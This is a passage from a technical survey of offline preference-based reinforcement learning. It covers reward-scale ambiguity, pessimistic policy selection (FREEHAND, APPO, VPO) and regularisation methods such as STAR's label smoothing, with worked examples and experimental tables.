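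Comparisons can leave this scale entirely open. In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that if no state-action pair appears twice in a preference dataset and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best-fitting labels are 1 for every step of a winning segment and −1 for every step of a losing one. With limits of −10 and 10, the same argument gives labels of 10 and −10, so the scale comes from the researcher's choice of limits. Segments in their experiments had 20 steps, so labels of 1 and −1 put every winner's total reward 40 above its loser's, even if the judge was nearly indifferent.

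A method can avoid the problem of an arbitrary reward scale by dividing the scale out, as TD3+BC does. Xu and colleagues also trained useful policies on labels of 1 and −1, despite their arbitrary scale. Across nine locomotion datasets, these policies scored a total of 586.9, compared with 506.0 for policies trained on a fitted reward model and 764.7 for those trained on the true rewards.

Dividing all the reward labels by the same factor cannot correct them if they are inflated by different amounts, which can happen when the judge compares some pairs of gaits far less often than others. But this is ordinary reward uncertainty, and the reward stage can correct for it by lowering the uncertain labels.

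The unknown constant in a reward model is more awkward. Hu and colleagues found it difficult to choose how many multiples $k$ of the spread to subtract. They settled on a rule that compares the mean predicted reward of the labelled data, $\mu$, with that of the unlabelled data, $\hat\mu$. Apart from a tiny term that prevents division by zero, it is

$$k=25\,\frac{\max(\mu-\hat\mu,\,0)}{|\mu|}.$$

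Doubling every reward leaves $k$ unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If $\mu$ is 1 and $\hat\mu$ is 0.9, $k$ is 2.5. Adding 1 to every reward lowers $k$ to 1.25, although the rewards fit the comparisons as well as before. The effect of the floor of 0 on the labels also depends on the constant. Numeric rewards come with a meaningful zero, so the rule makes sense for them. With comparisons, researchers would first have to fix the constant by convention, and their choice could affect the policy. This is a difficulty for sequential pessimism, but linking the reward penalty to the policy would not determine the constant either.

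### When cautious labels charge too much

Suppose comparisons show that steps A and B have a total reward of 1 and that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, but not how the total is split. Step-by-step pessimism assigns each step a reward of 0, because either step's reward could be 0.

| Option | Totals consistent with the data | Total of the cautious labels |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 to 1 | 0 |
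| B alone | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Sure option | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A program that uses these labels chooses the guaranteed 0.5, even though the path through A and B earns a total of 1 under every reward consistent with the data. The worst cases for A and B cannot both be true, because if A earns nothing, B earns 1.

With a plain reward model that splits the reward evenly, the program would choose correctly here. But if the path through both steps isn't available and the sure option is worth 0.4, the program picks A alone, because the even split values it at 0.5, although it may be worth nothing. Hu and colleagues' theoretical rule makes the same mistake, because the even split is the reward under which the best available option looks worst.

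The safe approach is to score each option by its own worst case, which is 1 for both steps together and 0 for either alone. No single pair of labels can produce these scores, since two labels of 0 don't add up to 1, so the worst-case reward has to depend on the policy. This is the only premise that lowering the labels cannot address. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, score each policy under the reward least favourable to it, though they note that the calculation is hard in general. If the program may randomise, this approach can also find options that no single action offers. For example, a coin flip between A and B averages 0.5 however the reward is split, which is more than the guaranteed 0.4.

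With linear rewards, the triangle inequality gives the size of the overcharge. Ignoring discounting, the uncertainty about a path's total reward satisfies

$$\Big\lVert\sum_t\phi_t\Big\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}\;\le\;\sum_t\lVert\phi_t\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}},$$

where $\phi_t$ is the feature vector at step $t$ and $\lVert\phi_t\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ is the uncertainty $\sigma$ at that step. Suppose a path has 100 steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. Separate deductions use the right-hand side, which is 10. If all the steps depend on the same uncertain feature, the left-hand side is also 10 and there is no overcharge. If their uncertainties are unrelated, it is only 1. If the data fix the total but not the split, it is close to 0. Comparisons of whole segments tend to leave this last kind of uncertainty, so the overcharge may be worse with comparisons than with the numeric rewards that Hu and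 colleagues used.

However, the excess penalty matters only if it changes the choice. If the sure option were worth 1.2, the program would be right to take it under either method. More varied comparisons could also determine how the reward is split, for example by pairing A with a step whose reward is already clear.

The example requires the program to track how the reward uncertainties of different steps are related, and to evaluate whole policies with that information. It doesn't involve value errors, so it doesn't require the reward penalty to depend on the critic's errors. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* comes close to evaluating policies this way. Its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, measures reward uncertainty on whole trajectories, so it would find no uncertainty about the path through A and B and would score it at 1.

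*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* subtracts separate penalties for uncertainty about rewards and transitions, and together they can penalize a policy too much. Suppose every trajectory earns between 0 and 1, and a policy has an estimated return of 0.6, a reward uncertainty of 0.5 and a transition uncertainty of 0.5. Its score is −0.4, which is below any possible return, so a policy that is certain to earn 0 would rank above it. The paper's formal objective avoids this by taking a single worst case over rewards and transitions together. The two subtractions are a simpler substitute for that objective.

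Repairing both errors together cannot remove every disadvantage of coarse labels. Ren and Xie's method fits the reward and the value function together, and it still has the extra factor of the horizon that they proved unavoidable.

### Asking better questions

If a judge is still available, better-chosen questions can reduce the reward uncertainty that makes caution hurt performance. Sim-OPRL learns a model of the environment from the behaviour dataset, generates simulated trajectories and has the judge compare them. It chooses questions optimistically, to learn about policies that might be the best, and the final policy pessimistically. Since a simulated trajectory can combine movements in new ways, it could show the judge A without B.

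Collecting more preference answers does not teach the program how the robot moves. For the simpler strategy of comparing recorded trajectories, *Preference Elicitation* proves an error bound that adds a transition term and a reward term. The transition term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded transitions, and the reward term does the same with the number of comparisons. If the transition term is 3 and the reward term is 4, collecting four times as many comparisons lowers the bound from 7 to 5, and even unlimited comparisons lower it only to 3. The final policy therefore still needs protection from transition errors. Sim-OPRL's questions also depend on a model that may be wrong.

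Zhang and colleagues also choose which recorded transitions to label, but with numeric rewards. Their method, SURE, labels a few transitions at random, trains a reward model and a policy, and uses both to choose the next batch. It favours transitions whose rewards are uncertain and from which the current policy can reach states that look valuable. The table shows the share of states each strategy had to label to reach 95% of the return achieved when every reward is known.

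| Strategy | Maze2d-Large | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty alone | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Reachability alone | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Random | 2.88% | 7.06% |

In the maze, choosing labels by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing them at random, presumably because much of the uncertainty was in places that a good policy never visits. This result is the best evidence that the policy should influence how researchers reduce reward uncertainty. It doesn't show that the penalties must be coupled, because SURE uses the policy only to choose labels. It then lowers the reward labels and trains the policy, in that order, as Hu and colleagues do.

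With a fixed preference dataset, neither method can ask anything. The program has to work with whatever uncertainty the existing comparisons left.

### Learning without a separate reward model

Another proposal is to remove the reward model, so that there is no separate reward error to repair. Inverse preference learning, from Hejna and Sadigh, trains a Q-function directly on the comparisons. It rearranges the Bellman equation to read off the reward that the Q-function implies,

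$$\hat r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

and puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a fitted reward.

Under the earlier split into reward error and Bellman residual, the residual is now zero by definition, so the whole overestimate counts as reward error. Suppose a step has a true reward of 1 and a true value of 100, and the Q-function puts its value at 101 while valuing the next state correctly at 100. With $\gamma=0.99$, the implied reward is 2. A comparison that includes this step might correct the mistake. Without one, the Q-function is as unconstrained at this step as a reward model would have been. The split between A and B, the scale and the behaviour of uncompared movements all remain undetermined.

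Removing the reward model didn't improve results in Xu and colleagues' tests. Across the nine locomotion datasets, inverse preference learning scored a total of 350.8, compared with 506.0 for a plain reward model, and it did better on only three of the nine. It had this lower total even though it could also use the full behaviour dataset without rewards, while the policies trained with the reward model learned only from the compared segments. The test is limited because the comparisons were scripted and Xu and colleagues were promoting a method of their own.

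Contrastive preference learning also removes the Q-function. It scores a segment by the discounted sum of the policy's log-probabilities for the recorded actions, $\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$, and trains the policy so that preferred segments score higher. It never bootstraps, so it avoids the value overestimation that bootstrapping causes.

Contrastive preference learning assumes that people prefer the segment with less regret, so it relies on the judge, instead of a value function, to take the future into account. In the earlier example of the two cars, a judge who only added up rewards would tend to prefer the clip that ends just before the crash. The method would treat that choice as evidence that speeding towards the wall was the better action, and no later step would correct it. The comparisons also give the policy no information about movements that don't appear in them, so the problem of thin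 preference data remains.

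## Choosing a policy against the worst plausible reward

When a program lowers its reward labels before training a policy, it evaluates every policy with the same cautious labels. The strict form of coupling instead scores each policy separately, using the policy's lowest value under any reward that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best fit. It then selects the policy with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator does this for linear rewards, and Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND algorithm extends the idea to reward models of any form.

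### FREEHAND, line by line

FREEHAND takes $N$ labelled pairs of whole trajectories, a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate rewards, a slack $\zeta$ and a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over trajectories. Its basic version assumes a known model of how the environment responds to actions. A candidate reward $r(\tau)$ may score a trajectory $\tau$ as a whole, so it could include qualities such as smoothness that no single step has. Let $L(r)$ be the log-probability of the recorded labels under reward $r$, and let $J(\pi;r)$ be the expected undiscounted total reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$.

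1. Find the best-fitting reward, $\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal G}L(r)$.
2. Form the confidence set $\mathcal R=\{r\in\mathcal G: L(r)\ge L(\hat r)-\zeta\}$.
3. Return the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

The slack controls how cautious the program is. With $\zeta=2$, the set keeps every reward under which the labels are at least 14% as probable as under the best fit. The theory sets $\zeta$ to a constant times $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$, where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The theory doesn't give the constant's value, so a user would have to tune the slack.

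Suppose the robot can stride or hop, and three rewards remain after step 2 with $\zeta=2$. Reward A fits the labels best. Their log-probability is 1.2 lower under B and 1.8 lower under C.

| Reward | Striding | Hopping | Recorded behaviour | Striding minus record | Hopping minus record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 11 | 5 | 8 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

A program that optimises only the best-fitting reward chooses hopping. FREEHAND scores each option by its lowest value under the three rewards, which is 1 for striding (under C) and −3 for hopping (under B), so it chooses striding. If A is the true reward, striding earns 4 less than hopping would, but it still does better than the recorded behaviour under all three rewards.

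Without the subtraction in step 3, the worst totals would be 4 for striding and 5 for hopping, so the program would select hopping. Striding's total is so low under C mainly because C gives every trajectory a low total. Such a constant cannot be identified from comparisons, but subtracting the record's value under the same reward removes it.

FREEHAND can also choose a random mixture. Hopping in 18% of episodes and striding in the rest raises the worst score from 1 to 1.9, because the mixture then has the same value under B and C.

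### The guarantee and what the data must cover

Let $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ be any policy we'd like to match, such as the best one. For a candidate reward $r$, define its error on a pair of trajectories as

$$\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)=\big[r^*(\tau^0)-r^*(\tau^1)\big]-\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2]}}\right\}.$$

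The numerator is the amount by which $r$ understates the target policy's advantage over the reference. The denominator is the typical size of $r$'s error on pairs like those the judge compared. A high coefficient means some candidate reward fits the comparisons well but greatly understates the target policy's advantage.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}};r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)\le C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

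where $c$ is a constant. The argument has three steps:

1. With high probability the confidence set contains the true reward, so the chosen policy's score is no higher than its true advantage over the reference.
2. The chosen policy has the highest score, so its score is at least the target's score.
3. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the target's true advantage and its score, which $C_r$ and the number of comparisons control.

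Errors about policies other than the target do not matter, as with the three gaits. If the target is the reference, $C_r$ is zero, and the bound implies that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. For this reason Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded behaviour as the reference.

The factor $\kappa$ appears because the learner observes choices instead of rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it is about 9.5 if total trajectory rewards span a range of 2 and about 22,000 if they span a range of 10. The required number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, so the bound is of little use for estimating practical dataset sizes for long tasks with large totals.

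### Why covering each step is not enough

In offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards, data that covers each state and action a good policy uses can be enough. With preferences over trajectories, that may not be enough even if the reward is a sum over steps. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example in which only the last two steps matter. In a version with our robot, half the recorded trajectories end with a stride then a hop, and the other half with a hop then a stride.

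| Last two steps | Recorded? | Total if each stride earns 1 | Total if each hop earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride, hop | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Hop, stride | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Stride, stride | No | 2 | 0 |
| Hop, hop | No | 0 | 2 |

Each movement makes up half the data at each step, so the per-step coverage ratio is at most 2 for every policy. But under either reward, all recorded trajectories have the same total, so when the judge compares two of them, it picks each with probability one half. A policy's losses under the two rewards add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 under one of them, however many comparisons the judge makes. A single trajectory with a reward recorded at each step would be enough to show which reward is correct.

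FREEHAND keeps both rewards in its confidence set. It scores either unrecorded ending at −1 and either recorded ending at 0, so it chooses the recorded behaviour. This choice loses 1, but no method can guarantee a smaller loss.

A second lower bound depends on how much more likely a trajectory can be under the target policy than in the data. Let $C_{\text{tr}}$ be the largest ratio of these two probabilities over all trajectories. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, every method's worst-case loss is at least of order $\sqrt{(C_{\text{tr}}-1)/N}$ once $N$ is large. FREEHAND nearly matches this bound, because $C_r$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$ when the reference is the recorded behaviour.

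That ratio can be enormous. Suppose the recorded robot flipped a fair coin at each of 100 steps to choose between a stride and a hop, and the target policy always strides. The per-step ratio is 2, but the whole-trajectory ratio is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If the reward could depend on the exact sequence, learning would be infeasible. Now suppose every candidate reward is a multiple of the number of strides. The target makes 50 more strides than the recorded average, and the typical difference between two recorded trajectories is about 7.1 strides. Then $C_r$ is $50/7.1$, or about 7, compared with a worst case of about $10^{15}$. Restrictions on the class of rewards can therefore matter far more than how often a trajectory appears in the data.

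Judges could instead compare single actions. Zhan and colleagues analyse a version in which judges choose by the optimal Q-function, and the program picks the action with the highest fitted advantage. Under their assumptions, it is enough for the data to cover the states that the best policy visits and, in those states, that policy's actions and a range of alternatives. Near-ties between the best action and the others must also be rare. The data need not cover whole trajectories, but the judges must be able to foresee the consequences of each action.

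### Two confidence sets when the dynamics are unknown

The basic version knows what happens after every action. FREEHAND-transition learns this too, by fitting a model of the transitions to the recorded trajectories at each time step. It keeps every transition model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, which gives a second confidence set $\mathcal P$. The program then solves

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R,\;P\in\mathcal P}\Big(J(\pi;r,P)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

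where $J(\pi;r,P)$ is the policy's expected total reward if the transitions follow $P$.

The worst case now combines one reward with one transition model. Suppose a hop lands safely with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, a safe landing earns between 0.2 and 1, and a fall earns 0. Ignoring the reference, the joint worst case is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. Some plausible pair of reward and transition model always produces the worst-case value, so this value cannot be lower than every possible return, whereas a score with two separate penalties can.

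The guarantee gains a second term,

$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $r_{\max}$ the largest possible total, $\mathcal N_P$ the size of the class of transition models and $C_P$ their coverage coefficient. Covering individual steps is enough to keep $C_P$ finite, even when the reward depends on whole trajectories, because the record shows the outcome of every step.

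### The cost of the search

Step 3 of FREEHAND is hard to carry out because, to score one policy, the program must search the confidence set for that policy's worst reward, which changes with the policy. Zhan and colleagues state, without proof, that this step is computationally hard in general. When the transitions are unknown, the program must run three nested searches, over policies, rewards and transition models.

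They suggest replacing the hard limit on the set with a price for fitting the labels badly:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\ J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]-\beta L(r).$$

Training can then alternate between two neural networks. The reward network is updated to give lower rewards to trajectories from the current policy and higher rewards to reference trajectories, while $\beta$ sets how strongly it must still fit the labels. The policy network is then updated to score higher under the new reward. This requires new trajectories from the current policy, so the environment must be known or simulated. Zhan and colleagues expect the method to work because a similar one performed well in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but they don't test it.

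A strong guarantee also doesn't mean a method will perform best. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) observe in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that practical heuristics such as conservative Q-learning often handle poor coverage better than methods with optimal theoretical guarantees.

### A game between a policy and a reward

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the confidence set with an algorithm called APPO. It treats learning as a game in which a policy $\pi$ tries to beat the recorded behaviour $\mu$, and an adversarial reward tries to reduce its advantage. For a given policy, the adversary minimises

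$$J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r;\hat r),$$

where the penalty for moving away from the best-fitting reward $\hat r$ is

$$\mathcal E(r;\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big]\Big|.$$

The penalty depends only on differences in reward between trajectories, so an unknown constant doesn't affect it. The penalty for changing a behaviour's reward therefore depends on how common that behaviour is in the record. Suppose 1% of recorded trajectories are hops, the policy always hops, and the adversary lowers the total reward of a hop by 1. The policy's advantage over the record falls by 0.99. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one hop, so $\mathcal E$ rises by about 0.02. The change benefits the adversary if $\lambda$ is below 50. If no recorded trajectory is a hop, $\mathcal E$ doesn't rise at all, and the adversary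 can lower the reward as far as the class of rewards allows.

In the theory, $\lambda$ is set just above $C_{\text{TR}}$, a bound on the ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under the best policy to its probability in the data. This limits how much the adversary can lower the best policy's estimated value, but still lets it lower the estimates for policies that the data cover much less well.

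FREEHAND builds its confidence set from the comparisons, whereas $\mathcal E$ averages over the behaviour dataset. If hops are common in the behaviour data but rare in the comparisons, the adversary is penalised heavily for lowering their reward, even though $\hat r$ may be little more than a guess for them. Kang and Oh's theorem deals with this by assuming that both datasets come from the same behaviour. Under that assumption, errors in $\hat r$ shrink as the number of comparisons grows, but the adversary doesn't correct them.

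To avoid running the policy, APPO rewrites the game in terms of a Q-function. If $Q$ gives the values of $\pi$ under reward $r$, then

$$J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\mu}\big[Q_h(s_h,\pi(s_h))-Q_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The program can estimate the right-hand side from recorded states. It can also recover the reward from $Q$ by rearranging the Bellman equation, as inverse preference learning does. APPO therefore searches over Q-functions and repeats two steps:

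1. Fit a Q-function that minimises this sum plus $\lambda\mathcal E$, using a transition model to compute the rewards that the Q-function implies.
2. Multiply the policy's probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

The first step lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those of recorded actions, much as conservative Q-learning does. But $\mathcal E$ also ties the implied rewards to the comparisons. After $T$ rounds, APPO returns the average of the policies.

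With $M$ labelled pairs and $N$ unlabelled pairs, and leaving out constants and the logarithms of the class sizes, the loss is at most about

$$C_{\text{TR}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H}{M}}+RH\sqrt{\frac{HT}{N}}+RH\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Running more rounds shrinks the last term but enlarges the middle one. Halving all three terms takes four times as many labels and rounds and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories. FREEHAND-transition would need only four times as many unlabelled trajectories, so APPO replaces an intractable search with a greater need for data. The bound assumes that the classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. Its finite number of actions also excludes the continuous motor commands of robots.

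The practical version departs further from the theorem. It uses the recorded next state instead of a transition model. It also takes the lower of two Q-functions, as TD3 does, and gives the adversarial term a fixed weight rather than one based on a measured coverage ratio.

Kang and Oh tested this version on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, with 500 scripted comparisons of 25-step segments. The ordinary method fits the same kind of reward model and then runs implicit Q-learning.

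| Task | Ordinary reward model | APPO | Implicit Q-learning with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 10.1 | 53.5 | 88.3 |
| Press button behind wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 56.3 |
| Turn dial | 61.4 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Close box | 29.1 | 18.2 | 93.4 |
| Sweep | 87.0 | 26.8 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into hole | 28.4 | 24.1 | 78.8 |
| Open drawer | 98.0 | 87.7 | 100.0 |
| Pull lever | 79.3 | 75.8 | 98.5 |

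With 500 comparisons, APPO's average success rate was 53.9%, against 49.2% for the ordinary method, but APPO did better on only three of the eight tasks. With 1,000 comparisons, the averages were 56.1% and 50.8%, and APPO did better on five tasks. Its success rate on the sweeping task fell from 26.8% with 500 comparisons to 17.4% with 1,000.

These results show that a method built on the max-min idea can run on neural networks and compete with simpler methods. They are weak evidence that coupling causes the improvement, because APPO and the ordinary method also train their value functions and policies differently. On two tasks, APPO beat implicit Q-learning trained on the true rewards, so at least part of its advantage there must come from something other than better handling of reward errors.

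### Penalising rewards that allow a high value

Value-incentivised preference optimisation, or VPO, finds a single cautious reward. Cen and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, developed it for language models and treated each complete answer as a single action. Let $\ell(r)=-L(r)$ be the preference loss, summed over the comparisons. The offline version minimises

$$\ell(r)+\alpha J^*(r),\qquad J^*(r)=\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

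The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The second term penalises a reward in proportion to the best value any policy could attain under it. Cen and colleagues also require the reward to average zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Without this constraint, the optimisation could keep lowering $J^*$ by subtracting an ever larger constant from every reward, which would not change the preference loss.

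If the record is the calibration policy and we ignore the KL term, the attainable values in the earlier example are 6 under A, 3 under B and 6 under C. With losses measured relative to A's, the objective is $6\alpha$ for A, $1.2+3\alpha$ for B and $1.8+6\alpha$ for C. VPO therefore selects A when $\alpha$ is below 0.4, which gives a policy that hops, and B when $\alpha$ is above 0.4, which gives one that strides.

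To see why this is pessimism, write out the maximum inside $J^*$. VPO solves

$$\min_r\max_\pi\Big\{\ell(r)+\alpha\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is convex in the reward and strongly concave in the policy. When the candidate rewards form a convex set, the minimum and maximum can therefore change places without affecting the solution. Dividing by $\alpha$ then gives

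$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\ell(r)}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

This is FREEHAND's rule with a penalty for poor fit instead of a fixed slack, plus the KL term. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this penalty, so the minimum can be reached at less plausible rewards and the policy becomes more cautious.

The exchange can fail for a set that isn't convex, such as our three separate rewards. With $\alpha=0.3$, VPO's original order selects A and hopping, but the max-min order selects striding, which scores 0.6 before the division by $\alpha$, compared with 0.3 for hopping. The rewards that a neural network can represent needn't form a convex set either.

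When the exchange holds, the KL term also helps with the earlier problem of steps A and B, whose rewards sum to 1 but are individually unknown. If A and B start with equal probabilities, VPO's policy gives them equal probabilities too, so it earns an average of 0.5 each time it chooses between them, whatever the true split.

### From a penalty to a loss on the policy

The inner maximum has an exact solution, $\pi_r(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

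$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}+\beta\log Z(s),$$

where $Z(s)$ is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a comparison of two actions in the same state, the terms with $Z$ cancel, so the program can compute the preference loss from the policy alone. This is how direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training language models, avoids a separate reward model.

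The same equation gives the penalty. Moving the first term to the left shows that $r-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z(s)$ for every action. Its average under $\pi_r$ is $J^*(r)$, so its average under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ must be $J^*(r)$ too. Since $r$ averages zero under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$,

$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_r(a|s)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\big].$$

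The term with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so VPO minimises the DPO loss minus $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log\pi(a|s)]$. The pessimistic penalty therefore trains the policy to imitate the calibration policy by giving high probability to the calibration policy's actions.

Suppose a judge compares a hop with a stride once and prefers the hop. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting and calibration probabilities, DPO pushes the probability of hopping towards 1. VPO settles at

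$$\pi(\text{hop})=\frac{1+\alpha/2}{1+\alpha},$$

which is 0.75 when $\alpha=1$. If the hop wins 100 comparisons out of 100, the figure rises to 0.995. In this case the penalty has the same effect as $\alpha$ extra comparisons split evenly, so it matters most where labels are scarce. A cloning penalty that ignores the labels, such as the one in TD3+BC, cannot make this distinction.

VPO also resists the misleading label in Zhu and colleagues' example, where one of 1,000 comparisons made two bad actions look best. If the calibration action is $a_3$, whose features are all zero, a small increase in the first weight lowers the preference loss by less than that increase, because only one label supports it. The same increase raises $J^*$ by its size times the probability of picking $a_1$ or $a_2$. At the minimum, the drop in loss equals $\alpha$ times the rise in $J^*$, so this probability is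 below $1/\alpha$. That bound is about 3% when $\alpha=\sqrt N$, as in Cen and colleagues' theorem.

For linear rewards, the theorem's bound on the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ if coverage is good. The bound depends on coverage of both the best policy and the policy that VPO learns, and the learned policy isn't known in advance. FREEHAND's guarantee doesn't depend on coverage of the learned policy. In simulated one-step problems with 10 or 50 actions, averaged over 50 runs, VPO consistently lost less than a method that treated the best-fitting reward as correct.

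This derivation is harder to apply to a walking robot. Chi and colleagues note that VPO's setting is a one-step decision problem. Cen and colleagues extend it to answers built one word-piece at a time, where the next state is the text so far plus the new piece. Two answers to the same prompt also start from the same state, so the unknown value of that state cancels. Two recorded walking segments usually start in different states, and their transitions may be random. VPO therefore addresses reward errors but does not provide a way to handle the value errors that come from learning an environment's dynamics.

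### Errors outside the confidence set

FREEHAND, APPO and VPO take the worst case over a class of candidate rewards, and their guarantees assume that the class contains the true reward. Suppose the judge dislikes limping, but every candidate reward depends only on speed and effort. Two policies with the same speed and effort then get the same score, even if one limps. Widening the slack doesn't help, because it only adds rewards that also don't depend on limping.

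The guarantees also assume a known formula for how rewards produce choices. In the earlier comparison of two car clips, the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge with the true reward prefers the clip that ends just before the crash. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the other clip, and some candidate reward predicts exactly that rate. Each comparison then lowers the true reward's log-probability by an average of 0.89 relative to this candidate. With a slack of 10, the true reward would typically leave the confidence set after about 12 comparisons. More comparisons make this worse, because the theoretical slack grows far more slowly than the gap in log-probability.

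Scripted labels also do not follow the formula. In Kang and Oh's tests, the script always labeled the segment with the higher true total reward as preferred if the gap exceeded 12.5, and otherwise recorded a tie. APPO's success rates therefore come from conditions that its theorem does not cover.

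## Regularising reward and policy in practice, and what the experiments show

Searching for the worst plausible reward is hard with neural networks, so most practical methods use restraints that need less computation. The simplest is dual regularisation, which puts one penalty on the reward model and another on the policy. The STAR algorithm does this, and its experiments measure what each penalty adds. DTR, PVO and OPRIDE make more use of the learned reward's structure or uncertainty when training a policy.

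### Smoothed labels

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, restrain the reward model with label smoothing. Instead of labelling the preferred segment 1 and the other 0, the program uses $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and it leaves ties at 0.5. The loss for a pair is then lowest when

$$\sum_t \hat r(\text{winner}) - \sum_t \hat r(\text{loser}) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

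This gap is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.9 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the value Bai and colleagues list in their settings. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Their reward model's output lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between two 50-step segments could still reach 100.

Smoothing treats every label as equally reliable. If a judge compares one pair once and another a hundred times, and the same segment in each pair always wins, both pairs get a fitted gap of 2.9. Value-incentivised preference optimisation, by contrast, relaxes its penalty as comparisons accumulate. Smoothing also shrinks large gaps that are real, fitting a true gap of 6 as 2.9. It has little effect on close calls, lowering the fitted gap only from 0.41 to 0.36 when the judge splits 60 to 40.

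In the experiments, even $\varepsilon = 0.01$ helped noticeably, while very large values introduced bias. The best $\varepsilon$ was small for tasks with many comparisons and larger for tasks with few. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on how uncertain the reward is, but the researcher has to set it by hand. Smoothing also applies only to compared segments, so the reward for a movement that appears in no comparison remains a guess.

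### A cautious reference policy

STAR's second penalty relies on an extra Q-function, $Q_\xi$, which bootstraps only from recorded actions. In the form that matches the limits Bai and colleagues state, it values the next state at

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim D}\big[e^{Q_\xi(s',a')/\beta}\big].$$

If three equally common recorded actions have values of 90, 100 and 110, this gives 103.1 with $\beta = 10$ and 107.8 with $\beta = 2$, and it approaches 110 as $\beta$ approaches 0. It serves much the same purpose as the expectile in implicit Q-learning.

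The program then defines a reference policy $\hat\pi(a|s)\propto e^{Q_\xi(s,a)}$ and penalises the learned policy for moving away from it. The printed objective adds the KL divergence to a quantity that the policy is supposed to maximise, which would reward the policy for moving away. The sign should presumably be negative:

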